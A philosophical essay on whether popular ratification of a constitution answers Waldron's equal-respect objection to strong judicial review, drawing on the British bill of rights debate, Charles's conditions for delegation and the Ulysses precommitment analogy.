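# Popular ratification of rights review and the equal-respect objection

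## The equal-respect objection and the reply that the people chose

Judicial review of legislation is the power of courts to test a statute against a constitution or a bill of rights. In the United States and many other countries, the judges' decision is final. If they find that a statute violates a right, the statute loses its effect, and the elected legislature cannot revive it by passing it again. The practice has spread quickly. Of the 106 constitutions that countries ratified between 1985 and 2008, 101 gave courts final powers of review (González-Ricoy 2013, *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*).

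Defenders value rights review as a protection for individuals and minorities. Some philosophers raise the equal-respect objection, which holds that review fails to treat citizens' judgment as equal because it lets a few unelected judges decide, for everyone, questions about rights on which informed people of good faith disagree. A common reply is that the citizens, voting as equals, gave the judges this power themselves when they adopted or amended their constitution.

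### Strong and weak review

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who has done most to develop the objection, directs it only at strong judicial review. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) calls review strong when courts may refuse to apply a statute because it violates rights, and when that refusal binds later cases so that the law is no longer applied. Under weak review, judges examine statutes for rights violations but must still apply them. British judges, for example, can declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The statute stays in force, though a minister may use a fast-track procedure to amend it. New Zealand judges must prefer a reading that fits the country's Bill of Rights wherever the words allow one, and must apply the statute even where the words rule one out.

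Canada falls between the two. *Constitutions as Living Trees* (Waluchow 2005) explains that Canadian judges may refuse to apply a statute, but a legislature can declare that a law operates "notwithstanding" certain Charter rights, subject to renewal every five years. Waldron nevertheless counted Canada as a strong system in 2006. Legislatures there seldom used the clause, and using it makes legislators look as if they are setting rights aside when they may only disagree with the judges about what those rights mean.

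In a hypothetical republic, voters adopted a constitution by referendum, 60 percent to 40. It guarantees freedom of speech and gives a supreme court of nine judges the final say on what that guarantee means. Thirty years later, the legislature makes it a crime to stir up racial hatred in public. Supporters of the law think that such abuse silences its targets and that free speech never covered it, while opponents think that protecting hateful opinions is exactly what the right is for. The court strikes down the law, ruling 5 to 4 that it violates freedom of speech.

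Real cases have followed much the same pattern. *Five to Four* (Waldron, 2014) recounts how, in *Citizens United*, five of the nine US Supreme Court justices overturned part of a campaign finance law that had passed the House of Representatives by 240 to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 40.

### Why them, and why by that procedure?

Waldron argues from four assumptions about the society in question:

1. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, with universal adult suffrage, fair elections and a legislature that deliberates.
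2. Its courts also work reasonably well. They are independent and mostly unelected.
3. Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. Those same people disagree, substantially and in good faith, about what the rights require.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth. Waldron means disagreement about central cases as well as marginal ones. Two people can care equally about free speech and still disagree about a racial hatred law, which both regard as a central case. A bill of rights will not settle their disagreement, because its drafters had to word it abstractly enough for both to support. Waldron is not a relativist, because he accepts that there may be a true answer about the speech law. But he thinks nobody can show it in a way that reasonable people could not deny. Not every objector deserves this consideration. Estlund (2000) gives the example of a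 citizen who rejects any proposal that would not make him king.

Waldron's core case against review depends on assumptions, and it may fail if one of them does. He accepts that it does not hold where a minority faces entrenched prejudice and has few allies, though he adds that the judges may share the prejudice.

A society of this kind needs a common rule about hate speech even though its members will not agree. They disagree about whether the legislature's decision violates rights, so saying that the decision stands unless it does would not settle the matter. The society needs a procedure that people on both sides can accept as legitimate. Waldron sorts the reasons for choosing one into outcome-related reasons, which concern the likelihood of a good decision, and process-related reasons, which concern who is entitled to take part.

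He finds no clear case for courts on outcomes, so he decides the question on process. Judges are insulated from public anger, but they tend to argue about text and precedent when the issue is moral, and American courts struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935. The British Parliament, whose statutes no court could strike down, debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty seriously in the 1960s and liberalised the law on all three.

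On the day the speech law passes, an opponent might ask why some five hundred legislators should decide a question of rights for millions of people, and why the votes of the legislators who agreed with her did not count for more. Waldron thinks both questions have a decent answer. She had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and they decided by majority, which is the fairest rule available for a choice between two options.

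Majority rule is fair in a precise sense. Each vote in favour counts as +1 and each vote against as −1, and the sign of the total decides the outcome. If two voters exchange ballots, the total stays the same, so nobody's vote weighs more than another's. If everyone switches sides, the result reverses, so the rule favours neither option. The vote is tied only when the total is zero, and a single changed vote is enough to break the tie. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule has all of these properties. Citizens use majority voting to elect legislators, and legislators use it among themselves, so the two stages together come roughly as close to a vote of the whole citizenry as a large country can manage. District boundaries can distort the first stage, but Waldron asks only for reasonable fairness.

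A supporter of the law can ask the same questions about the judges on the day the court voids it, including why these nine people should decide. Waldron grants that the judges have some legitimacy because elected politicians chose them. But he treats legitimacy as comparative, and legislators have to face her again at the next election while judges do not. Waluchow objects that in a representative democracy the citizen does not decide in either case, so the issue is which set of officials should get the task. That is true, but the two sets do not have equally strong claims to it, because her equal vote affects the legislature directly and regularly but affects the court only weakly, through appointments that may be decades old.

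A citizen can insist on counting as an equal because the decision binds her, but a judge votes as part of a job and represents nobody, so the fairness argument for majority rule gives little reason for five judges to prevail over four. In *Five to Four*, Waldron looks for a substitute in accuracy. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that if independent voters are each more often right than wrong, their majority is right more often than they are individually. With nine judges who each have a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time. But that figure averages over lopsided and close votes. When the judges split 5 to 4, four votes on each side cancel out, and on the same assumptions the chance that the five are right is only 60 percent, the same as for a single judge. The losing citizen probably does not accept even that figure, since she thinks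 these judges are bad at this particular question.

Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher and Waldron's main opponent here, replied that a society may want judges to check a legislature's majority and still let the top court vote by majority, because no further court exists to check it. Waldron concedes that this answers the charge of inconsistency. It does not give a positive reason for bare majorities, and some places require more than that. Nebraska, for example, requires five of its seven judges to agree before they can hold a statute unconstitutional. But Waldron also says he does not mean the puzzle to discredit review. The objection therefore rests mainly on who decides, and the supporter of the speech law would still have most of her complaint if the court had been unanimous.

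### A complaint about respect

Waldron explains the difference between process and outcome with the example of a parent on a bus. The parent, not another passenger, should decide whether to discipline her child, even if the passenger would decide better. A citizen can make the same kind of claim about a law that binds her. She may be glad that the court struck down the speech law and still resent that nobody had to count her opinion.

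The resentment has a basis in what rights presuppose. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron argues that to recognise someone as a holder of rights is to trust her capacity to think responsibly about her own interests and those of others, the same capacity that qualifies her to share in making the laws. Taking disputed rights away from her vote withdraws some of that trust. This is why Waldron in 2006 called review a "rather insulting form of disenfranchisement". Dworkin himself allowed that if unelected experts struck down tax laws and always substituted fairer ones, the better taxes could not make up for the "loss in self-government".

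*Participation* (Waldron 1998) treats the right to take part as the appropriate right to invoke when reasonable people disagree about what their other rights are. This does not mean that voting ranks above free speech.

The political theorist Charles Beitz thought this view of respect too narrow. As Eisgruber (2012) paraphrases him in *Democracy and Disagreement*, equal respect depends partly on how people are treated, whatever the procedure. A man whose neighbours abuse him for his race could say that the ruling disrespects him by leaving him exposed, and a speaker imprisoned under the statute could say the same about the statute. Waldron answers that a divided society cannot choose its procedures by this standard, because its members disagree about which treatment is respectful. Beitz may still be right about what respect includes.

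Another defence of review also rests on process. *Democracy and Judicial Review* presents a court as a place where an individual can vindicate her rights against the government much as she would against a neighbour, which has value whether or not the court's decisions are better. This benefits the speaker facing prison but is less help to the citizen whose statute has been struck down. Waldron replies to such arguments that people tend to go to court on these matters when they want their opinions to carry more weight than an equal vote would give them.

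### The ratification argument

The reply that the people chose review starts from an old idea. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the case in which the US Supreme Court set out its power to refuse effect to unconstitutional statutes, Chief Justice John Marshall began from the people's "original right to establish" principles for their future government. *Judicial Power and Popular Sovereignty*, a chapter by Waldron, takes this premise as its starting point and calls it the principle of popular sovereignty. Built up into a full answer to the equal-respect objection, the ratification argument runs as follows:

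1. The people may decide which form of government they will have.
2. They decided by a procedure that counted each citizen's judgment equally.
3. What they approved included strong judicial review.
4. Their approval still counts for the people whom the court binds today.
5. Someone who had an equal say in choosing a decision-maker suffers no disrespect when that decision-maker later rules against her.

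It follows that the citizen who loses in court has already had the equal respect that she was owed.

Premises 2 and 3 are historical claims, which can be checked by looking at who was allowed to vote and what they were asked to decide. Some versions of the argument require more than a fair count of votes. As González-Ricoy describes it, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's account holds that citizens at rare constitutional moments engage deeply, argue at length and reach a wide consensus, while ordinary legislation results from bargaining among politicians whom few people are watching. On this view, a court that enforces the earlier constitutional decision over ordinary legislation protects the more democratic decision.

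Cases like arbitration make Premise 5 appealing. If two neighbours who disagree about a fence appoint an arbitrator, the loser may think the ruling wrong but can hardly call it an insult. But both neighbours had to agree to the arbitration, whereas in a referendum 60 percent of the voters can appoint the arbitrator for everyone, including those who voted no. Waldron gives the whole reply only a few lines in 2006 because, he argues, voters who adopt abstract rights have not settled the later disputes about them.

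### What a vote might establish

People who appeal to ratification may be claiming any of three things, and a vote that supports one need not support the others.

The most modest claim is that there is reason to set up the court and obey it. Waldron can accept a version of this, since he agrees that a people who want such a court should have one. The claim also has support that does not depend on any vote. Fallon (2008) argues in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* that political legitimacy is broader than democratic legitimacy, and that citizens can have good reason to respect a less democratic institution if it helps protect rights. He compares review to the rule that a criminal jury must be unanimous, which allows more mistaken acquittals so that there are fewer mistaken convictions. If violating a right is worse than overprotecting one, it makes sense to give both legislature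 and court a veto, even if judges are no wiser than legislators. Fallon would give courts a smaller role where fundamental rights conflict, and supporters of the speech law think it is such a case.

A bolder claim is that ratification makes the court democratic. This confuses popular sovereignty, the people's authority to choose a form of government, with democratic government, which is one of the forms they might choose. González-Ricoy accepts the distinction but defends part of the claim. He thinks democratic adoption is most of what could make rights democratic when they have little to do with the political system, as with environmental rights. On his view, whether political rights are democratic depends on their content. He counts freedom of speech as a political right, so even on his account the referendum would not make the free speech clause democratic.

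To answer the equal-respect objection, a reply must show that the losing citizen no longer has grounds to feel slighted, and reasons to obey will not show this. In *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, Brettschneider (2011) describes someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for coffee in order to help an accident victim. He was right to stop, but he still owes the friend an apology. Brettschneider thinks the US Supreme Court was likewise right to strike down a Texas law against flag burning in 1989, but that democracy still lost something because judges, not legislators, removed the law.

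But the claim about respect might also succeed where the claim about democracy fails. The neighbours' arbitrator is not a democratic institution, but the loser has not been insulted. The ratification argument is most plausible here, if what holds for two neighbours who both agreed also holds for a whole people who did not all agree.

### Four complainants

Whether the reply that the people chose answers the equal-respect objection may depend on who is asking. Four people in the imagined republic supported the speech law and must now live with the ruling. Each wants to know why the opinion of five judges should count for more than his or her own.

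The No voter was among the 40 percent who opposed the constitution. She had an equal vote and lost fairly, so she doesn't dispute premise 2. But she never accepted the court, and she finds it odd to be told that a majority vote was enough to give the judges their power when a majority vote in the legislature is not enough to make the speech law stand.

The Yes voter wanted a court that would protect unpopular opinions, and did not expect it to protect racial abuse. He cannot say that nobody asked him, but he can say that he approved a text and an institution, and that he would have voted against this reading of the text. Someone who regrets electing a legislator can vote for another one at the next election, but he has no such vote on the judges.

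The third complainant was an adult living in the republic at the time of the referendum, but the electoral law barred her from voting. Countries have denied people the vote because of their sex, race or lack of property, among other grounds. Premise 2 is false in her case. If she has since gained the vote, she can help elect legislators who favour the speech law, but she cannot use her vote to put their law into effect.

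The person born later is twenty-eight. He could not vote in the referendum because it took place before he was born, but he has voted in every election since he came of age. Anyone who applies the ratification argument to him has to defend premise 4 and explain how other people's approval can stand in for his. He is free to campaign for an amendment. But if the constitution requires a two-thirds majority to amend it, the five judges would still prevail even if 60 percent of his fellow citizens agreed with him about the speech law.

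## The proposed British bill of rights: does a vote make an institution democratic?

Britain has no single constitutional document, and its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. By the late 1980s some politicians and lawyers thought that this left rights too weakly protected. In a 1989 House of Commons debate on a bill of rights (Hansard), an MP complained that Britain was compromising liberty case by case, and cited its response to a European Court of Human Rights ruling against detention in Northern Ireland. The MP quoted Ronald Dworkin, then a professor at Oxford, who argued for a bill of rights himself in the pamphlet *A Bill of Rights for Britain* (1990). Some campaigners wanted a complete written constitution, but according to an essay in the London Review of Books (1991), Dworkin was among those who asked only for a bill of rights.

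### What the polls asked

If judges could enforce a bill of rights against Parliament, they could overrule the people's elected representatives. Dworkin replied, in part, that the people wanted this. He cited a 1986 poll in which 71 percent of respondents thought a bill of rights would improve British democracy.

As González-Ricoy explains, Dworkin took the figure as a sign of a preference that would still have to survive a period of intense public debate, not as proof. Critics of review complain that it constrains temporary majorities, and a poll that records one such majority does not rebut that complaint. If the support lasted, Dworkin thought, the British people would have shown that they endorsed a bill of rights. The democratic objection would then defeat itself, because people who believe that the majority should decide would have to explain why it could not decide on this.

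Some of the 71 percent may not have wanted strong judicial review, since a country can adopt a bill of rights and still leave the last word with its legislature. *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review* (Charles 2013), a master's thesis in political science at Duke University, cites the same figure as support for strong review. By González-Ricoy's account of the poll, that goes beyond what the pollsters asked.

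ARK's *Northern Ireland Social Attitudes Survey* for 1990 asked whether there should be a UK bill of rights that would give courts, not Parliament, the final say on laws or government actions "which threaten basic freedoms". Of respondents, 23 percent said there definitely should be and 36 percent said there probably should. Only 15 percent were against, and 25 percent could not choose. The proposal was easy to like because it was worded as if everyone knows which laws threaten basic freedoms. Someone who supports a law against racial abuse could say yes without imagining that judges might put her law in that category. A later MORI poll for the Rowntree Reform Trust, which The Independent reported, found 79 percent in favour of a bill of rights.

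These surveys show that the idea was popular, but they are weak evidence that the British had approved judicial supremacy. But Dworkin's argument was about what would follow if the support lasted through a real debate. Suppose Britain had held that debate and 71 percent had then voted in a referendum for a bill of rights with strong judicial review. It would still be unclear whether their vote had made the court's power democratic.

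### Voting for a dictator

Waldron thought that a vote would not make an institution democratic, and said so in *A right-based critique of constitutional rights* (1993) and again in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He agreed that if the people want a regime of constitutional rights, they should have it. But he distinguished the reasons for carrying out a proposal from the character of the proposal. If a people voted to experiment with dictatorship, democratic principles might be a reason to let them, but, in a line González-Ricoy quotes, "it would not follow that dictatorship is democratic."

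The argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving something absurd from it:

1. Suppose that an arrangement is democratic whenever the people adopt it by a democratic procedure.
2. A people could adopt a dictatorship by a democratic procedure.
3. That dictatorship would then be democratic.
4. But no dictatorship is democratic, because citizens have no equal say in what the dictator decides.
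5. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

González-Ricoy gives other examples that would work equally well, such as a vote to disenfranchise a group of citizens or elect a president for life.

The argument uses the dictator only as a counterexample to a general rule about what voting can do. One counterexample is enough to refute such a rule, so judges need not be like dictators for the argument to work. Aileen Kavanagh, whom Charles quotes, objects to Waldron's phrase "judicial aristocracy" because review is one procedure within a government that leaves most political decisions to elected politicians. She is right about the scale of the courts' power, and a country with strong review is far more democratic than a dictatorship, but neither point rescues the general rule.

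A defender of the rule might deny step 2. The political scientist Herbert McClosky argued in 1949 that the majority principle cannot authorise its own abolition, so a majority that votes for a dictator exceeds its authority. This argument creates a problem for anyone who wants to defend the British referendum, because strong review also takes some decisions away from the majority. A principle that forbids majorities to give up their power might therefore forbid the court as well as the dictator.

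Waldron traces the mistake in step 1 to confusing popular sovereignty with democratic government. A sovereign people may choose monarchy or oligarchy as well as democracy. A democracy is democratic because of how it works once they have chosen it, with every citizen having an equal vote and the majority prevailing where people cannot agree. The difference is clearest at the founding of a state, when one can compare the procedure the founders used to make their choice with the procedures they chose for all later decisions.

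He does not conclude that the manner of adoption is unimportant. An essay on the website of the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, retells a thought experiment in which two countries consider replacing their voting system with a more democratic one. In one of them the monarch loses patience with Parliament and imposes the new system by decree. In the other the citizens debate the change and adopt it by referendum, as New Zealand's voters did when they changed theirs. Both countries end up with the same system, but Waldron thinks that only the second has reached it democratically. With his dictatorship example, this gives four possibilities:

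| | Citizens have an equal say in later decisions | Citizens do not have an equal say |
|---|---|---|
| **The people voted for it** | Voting reform by referendum | An elected dictatorship |
| **Someone imposed it** | Voting reform by royal decree | A dictatorship that began with a coup |

The example of the monarch was aimed at a newer argument of Dworkin's. As Waldron reads *Freedom's Law* (1996), Dworkin argued that judicial review can secure the conditions that make majority decisions legitimate, and is therefore favourable to democracy whoever chose it, and he no longer relied on the claim that the people had chosen it. On that view, a British court with strong powers could be fully democratic even if 71 percent had opposed it. So Dworkin's later position does not help the ratification argument, which depends on the people's choice making a difference.

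The reductio proves only that a democratic vote is not enough to make an institution democratic. To show that courts with strong review are undemocratic, Waldron needs his separate argument about the citizen's equal say. Charles therefore treats the reductio as a challenge to defenders of review to show that the institution is legitimate. The reductio is also compatible with Fallon's suggestion, which Charles quotes, that adoption by a fairly democratic process may leave a court with a "continuing residue" of democratic legitimacy, even in later cases where people reasonably disagree about rights. To rule this out, Waldron would have to show that the way people adopt an institution adds nothing to its democratic character.

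### Political and non-political rights

González-Ricoy thinks Waldron is right about this for some rights and wrong for others. He distinguishes the content of a right from how people adopted it, and asks which of the two makes a particular law democratic.

For political rights, which help constitute the form of government, he finds that only the content matters. The Allies largely imposed Japan's 1947 constitution after the Second World War. It guarantees the people's right to choose and dismiss their public officials and forbids the state to deny anyone the vote because of race, sex, education or property, among other grounds. These provisions make Japan's electoral law democratic even though the Japanese people had little say in adopting them.

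Spain is an example of the opposite kind. In 2002 large majorities in both houses of parliament, with strong popular support, changed the law so that parties associated with terrorism could lose their legal status. The next year the Supreme Court outlawed the Basque separatist party Batasuna. Critics said the change was undemocratic because it in effect disenfranchised roughly 200,000 Batasuna voters, while supporters said it protected democracy from its enemies. Both sides argued mainly about what the law did, and hardly anyone thought the size of the parliamentary majority could settle the matter.

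González-Ricoy argues that non-political rights and policies are different because their content has little to do with how a country is governed. Italians adopted a ban on nuclear energy after a referendum in 1987 and confirmed it in another in 2011. Someone who calls the ban democratic presumably means that the Italian people decided on it, not that a country without nuclear power is more democratic than one with it. To check whether she is right, one would look at turnout, public debate, the quality of the information and the size of the majority. The Japanese constitution also bans forced marriage. Since the Allies imposed it, González-Ricoy concludes that this ban is not democratic, although the right to vote in the same document is.

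That conclusion sounds odd, and he considers the objection that "democratic" does not apply to such rights, much as "fast" applies to swimmers but not to weightlifters. He answers that people do talk this way, and that it is better to make sense of what they say than to dismiss it. It is harder to separate non-political rights from the preconditions of democracy. Women whose families can force them to marry may not be able to act independently in politics, so the ban on forced marriage could count as a precondition, and its content would then matter after all. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas treats all basic rights as preconditions of this kind, which would leave González-Ricoy with almost no non-political rights. González-Ricoy thinks Habermas goes too far, at least for rights such as protection against ecological damage.

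Even if the distinction holds, the account does not cover the court's power. González-Ricoy defines constitutional rights as rights that are written into a hard-to-amend constitution and protected by courts that review legislation. His definition therefore combines a rule, such as the ban on forced marriage, with a power to decide what the rule requires when people disagree. By his own test, that power is political whether the judges are ruling on free speech or on marriage, because a provision that lets nine judges void an elected legislature's laws helps to constitute the form of government as surely as an electoral law does. Whether the power is democratic must then depend on how it works, even if voters approved it in a referendum.

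In the Italian example, voters answered a specific question about nuclear energy. If they had instead approved a general right to a healthy environment, and a court had later ruled that nuclear power violated it, the judges would have decided on the ban, even though the voters had approved the right. González-Ricoy could reply, as Ackerman does, that judges who enforce the voters' decision against an ordinary statute protect the more democratic of the two. This is a good reply when it is clear what the voters decided. It fails when citizens reasonably disagree about what they decided, which is when the equal-respect objection arises. González-Ricoy's argument is compatible with this limit, since he sets out to answer only one of Waldron's criticisms.

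### When a majority may give up power

The ratification argument does not need the court to be democratic, because its fifth premise is only that someone who had an equal say in choosing a decision-maker suffers no disrespect when that decision-maker later rules against her. But the dictator example is a problem for this premise too. Suppose a fair vote installs a dictator, who then abolishes the law against racial abuse. A citizen who supports the law had an equal say in choosing him. If the premise held without exception, she could not complain that her judgment no longer counts, which is very hard to believe. A defender of the premise therefore has to say what kinds of power a majority may hand over, and to whom.

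Charles offers a way to do this. He is interested in what he calls delegation decisions, in which a majority gives final authority over some issue to a procedure other than majority vote, and a later simple majority cannot take it back. A minimum wage law is not a delegation decision, and neither is the creation of an agency whose rulings the legislature can reverse. When a citizen dislikes an ordinary law, the government can tell her that it came from a fair vote. Once the majority has given its power away, the government can no longer say this about the decisions that follow. Charles concludes that delegation needs more justification than ordinary legislation does, and he sets three conditions for it:

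1. The issue must be one that some procedure other than majority vote can properly decide.
2. The new procedure must be fair.
3. The new procedure must suit the issue. Tossing a coin is fair, but it is no way to decide whether someone is guilty of murder.

None of Charles's conditions requires the new decision-maker to reach better results, because he is writing for people who, like Waldron, judge political institutions mainly by their procedures.

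An elected dictator fails all three. He takes over every issue, including matters of general policy that Charles thinks only a majority may decide. His will is arbitrary, even if he is kind, so the procedure is unfair. And one person's will is an unsuitable way to decide at least some of the unlimited range of questions he controls.

Charles argues that a constitutional court passes. It decides only disputes about the bill of rights, which he regards as matters of principle (what individuals are owed) rather than policy (what would benefit the community as a whole). The procedure is fair if each side has an equal opportunity to persuade the judges and the result would be the same if the litigants changed places. It suits questions about rights because judges deliberate, publish their reasons, apply general principles and have no stake in the outcome. Charles is describing an ideal court,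 and he accepts that real ones may fall well short of it.

Waldron would object at the first condition. In a passage from his 1993 article that Charles quotes, he describes the right to democracy as a right to take part in decisions on "issues of high principle" as well as on social and economic policy. For him, the issues that Charles most wants to delegate are among those on which citizens have the strongest claim to a vote. Charles suggests that counting everyone equally may be out of place if questions about rights have right answers, since nobody would settle slavery by counting the slave-owners and the people they had enslaved. Waldron accepts that there may be right answers, but he argues that citizens still disagree about them even when they take one another's rights seriously, which citizens in a society of slave-owners do not. Charles concedes that if majority decision is the only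 fair and suitable procedure for every public issue, no delegation can pass his test, and he expects Waldron to take roughly this view.

Waldron and Charles both discuss Dworkin's example of an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless someone goes overboard. It would be wrong to choose the victim by majority vote, because friendships and grudges would decide the result. Waldron agrees, and Charles takes this as evidence that majority voting does not suit every question of principle. But Waldron adds that the passengers may properly vote on a general rule, such as drawing lots or sacrificing whoever is least likely to survive anyway. A law against stirring up racial hatred is also a general rule. The example gives a good reason to leave criminal verdicts to courts, since choosing which defendant to punish is like choosing a victim, but it gives no reason to take legislation away from a majority.

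The fairness condition raises a different problem about who is treated fairly. Charles borrows the idea of anonymity from May's theorem about majority rule, but he applies it to litigants, while the theorem applies it to voters. Suppose a court strikes down the speech law by 5 votes to 4, and one of the five judges then exchanges opinions with a citizen who supports the law. The court now upholds the law by 5 to 4. The same two opinions exist, and the result has changed only because of who holds them. A legislator who exchanged opinions with a constituent could also change a result, but constituents choose their legislators in elections that treat their votes anonymously. A court can be completely fair to the litigants without giving the citizen who supports the speech law an equal part in the decision.

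Charles also uses the 71 percent poll here as evidence that the British public regarded strong review as fair. Even if the respondents had been thinking of strong review, their opinion would not answer the objection of a citizen in the remaining 29 percent who thought strong review was unfair to her.

On the third condition, Waldron denies that judges reason about rights better than legislators do. Charles replies that they only need to be good at it. That is reasonable, but it makes the condition fairly easy to satisfy. If voters gave the final say on rights to a single distinguished lawyer for life, and she heard both sides of every case, published careful reasons and had nothing to gain from the result, she would seem to meet all three conditions. The conditions rule out a dictator's unlimited scope and arbitrary will, but they still allow one unelected person to have the last word on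 what everyone's rights are. That is the part of dictatorship that most resembles the target of the equal-respect objection.

Charles agrees with Waldron that a majority vote cannot make a court democratic. He argues only that a majority's decision to create one can be legitimate. He also accuses Waldron of moving too quickly from "undemocratic" to "illegitimate". That is a fair criticism of the reductio taken alone, but Waldron also thinks strong review is illegitimate because it denies citizens an equal say on questions about which they reasonably disagree.

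If Britain had adopted strong review by referendum, Charles's conditions would have answered some of the four complainants better than others. The No voter could be sure that the majority had not subjected her to a tyrant, but she would still have lost her say on disputed rights. The Yes voter would have the weakest complaint, even if he rejects a particular ruling, because he chose a procedure that treats litigants fairly. Anyone the electoral law had excluded from the referendum could point out that Charles assumes a fair majority vote at the start. As for the person born later, the conditions limit what a majority may delegate but not how long the delegation may last.

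### The Human Rights Act

Britain never held that referendum. In 1998, Parliament brought the rights in the European Convention into domestic law through an ordinary statute, the Human Rights Act. The Act gave judges only weak review, and Parliament can amend or repeal it by a simple majority. In Charles's terms, Parliament did not make a delegation decision, so the Act does not need the extra justification he demands for strong review.

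Voters never ratified the Act, yet the complainants have less to object to than they would if 71 percent of voters had approved strong review. This is almost the reverse of what the ratification argument implies. If British judges declared the speech law incompatible with freedom of expression, the law would remain in force while Parliament decided what to do. A citizen who had always opposed the Act could vote for a party that promised to repeal it, and one who supported the Act but rejected this declaration could press MPs to keep the law. Someone who was not allowed to vote in 1998, or was not yet born, could do either once she had the vote. An equal vote would not guarantee any of them success, but it would bear on the decision they care about.

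In practice Parliament usually follows the judges. According to The Independent's *Do the British public want human rights?*, it had responded positively to 18 of the 19 definitive declarations that British courts had made by August 2011. Waldron counted Canada as a country with strong review partly because its legislatures so rarely used their power to override the courts. That reasoning applies less well to Britain, because a British statute survives unless Parliament or ministers act, whereas a Canadian legislature has to take a special step to save its statute. The figure also does not show why Parliament complied. MPs may have come to agree with the judges, or they may have thought that defying them would be too damaging politically.

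Leaving the final say with Parliament disadvantages unpopular people. The same article argues that elected institutions cannot adequately protect small and vulnerable minorities, such as asylum-seekers and prisoners. Many asylum-seekers and most convicted prisoners in Britain cannot vote. A complainant who cannot vote gains little from the fact that other people's votes count equally, and she may prefer a court that can strike down the law that harms her. Her objection to Parliament's final say is serious, but a referendum on strong review would not have answered it, because she could not have voted in that either.

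Murray (2019), in *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory*, recounts that the Conservative Party published plans before the 2015 general election to replace the Act with a British Bill of Rights, won a majority, and by 2018 had put the plans on hold during Brexit. In October 2025 the party promised to repeal the Act and leave the European Convention if it won the next general election. Voters at a general election choose between parties on many issues at once, so a victory would not show that most of them wanted this change. A referendum would be better evidence. But if voters used it to approve a new bill of rights with strong review, the supporter of the speech law would gain one vote on the constitution and lose the influence her vote now has over whether the law survives.

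## Ulysses and the mast: review as a people binding itself

Some defenders of strong review argue that a citizen who votes for it remains as self-governing as before. They compare a people that adopts judicially enforced rights with a person who ties her own hands because she expects to be tempted into something she would regret. Philosophers call this a precommitment, a decision made now to block or hinder certain decisions later. If the comparison holds, the court that struck down the speech law was carrying out the citizens' own earlier decision rather than replacing anyone's opinion with the judges' own.

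### The captain and the crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the sirens, whose singing makes sailors jump overboard or steer onto the rocks. He wants to hear them and survive, so he orders his crew to plug their ears, tie him to the mast and keep him there until they have passed the sirens, however desperately he begs. When he hears the song, he begs to be released, and they refuse.

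Political writers have used the story for centuries. Jon Elster opens the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) with Spinoza's comparison of a kingdom's fundamental laws to Ulysses' first order. Spinoza argues that ministers who refuse a royal command that breaks those laws are still obeying the king, because the laws are his permanent decrees. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, cites an American senator who in 1871 described constitutions as chains that men put on in their sane moments so that they will not kill themselves in a frenzy.

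In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), the philosopher János Kis distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from its exercise to explain how Ulysses can govern himself while tied to a mast. The ropes increase his capacity because they let the judgment he stands by prevail over an impulse that he disowns beforehand and would regret afterwards. But he has also put himself in other people's power, which threatens his autonomy in a different way. His exact orders remove that threat because they leave the crew nothing to decide, so what happens on the ship is still his decision. If he had told them to untie him whenever they thought best, the decision would have been theirs.

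In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster had already set out what counts as binding oneself. By Rothwell's account, he required the person to act at one time to make a particular decision more likely at a later time. The act must also set something in motion in the outside world. A smoker who resolves to be strong is relying on the same will that she expects to fail, whereas one who stops buying cigarettes has changed her situation. Finally, an omission does not count, because staying in a situation is no evidence that someone would have chosen to enter it. By that test, the citizen born after the referendum has not bound himself just by failing to get the constitution amended.

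Some constitutional cases fit the story well. Suppose a constitution forbids the government to postpone elections, and a frightened legislature postpones one during a war. A court that voids the postponement does almost exactly what the crew did. The rule is precise, the voters who adopted it foresaw the danger, and the legislators may be grateful after the war. The law against stirring up racial hatred is much harder to fit to the story, because the legislators may have been neither frightened nor confused when they passed it.

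### What free and equal citizens could choose

The political philosopher Samuel Freeman developed a version of the idea that does not rely on panics. In *Constitutional democracy and the legitimacy of judicial review*, Freeman (1990) argues that democracy is more basically a form of sovereignty, whereas Waldron treats it as one form of government among others. Freeman takes from Locke, Rousseau, Kant and Rawls a picture of equal, independent citizens who originally hold all political authority between them. On his account, that status includes certain equal basic rights as well as the right to vote.

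Freeman argues that when free and equal persons exercise constituent power, the power to make a constitution, they could choose judicial review as one means of protecting their basic rights. This would be a shared precommitment to remain one another's equals while they use their political rights in ordinary legislation. He does not defend review everywhere, and he discusses when it is appropriate. His argument also avoids Waldron's example of the elected dictator, because people who wanted to preserve their equal status could not choose a dictatorship for that purpose.

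Freeman says that such citizens *could* choose review, not that any actual citizens did. Rothwell explains that some theories of political consent require people to actually consent, while others depend on whether people would or should consent, given their values and the reasons that apply to them.

An argument about what free and equal citizens *would* choose applies to everyone, including the woman whom the electoral law kept from voting and the man born later. But it makes the referendum almost irrelevant. If the reasons for review are good enough to settle what such citizens would choose, they are equally good in a country that never held a vote and in one that voted No. Somebody also has to work out what the imagined citizens would choose, and people disagree about that just as they disagree about rights. Waldron starts from much the same picture of the citizen as Freeman and concludes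 that such people would give their legislature the final say. The No voter in the imagined republic could add that she was a free and equal citizen when she considered review and voted against it.

An actual vote matters more under the weaker claim, that they *could* choose review. This claim allows that several arrangements, perhaps including both strong review and parliamentary supremacy, are compatible with everyone's equal status. A country still has to pick one, and a referendum is a fair way to do so. But the vote then selects among arrangements that already treat citizens as equals, and it does not make a disrespectful arrangement respectful. Freeman would therefore have to show that strong review is one of the acceptable arrangements before ratification could help, and the equal-respect objection denies that it is.

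### Rules that a people needs in order to act

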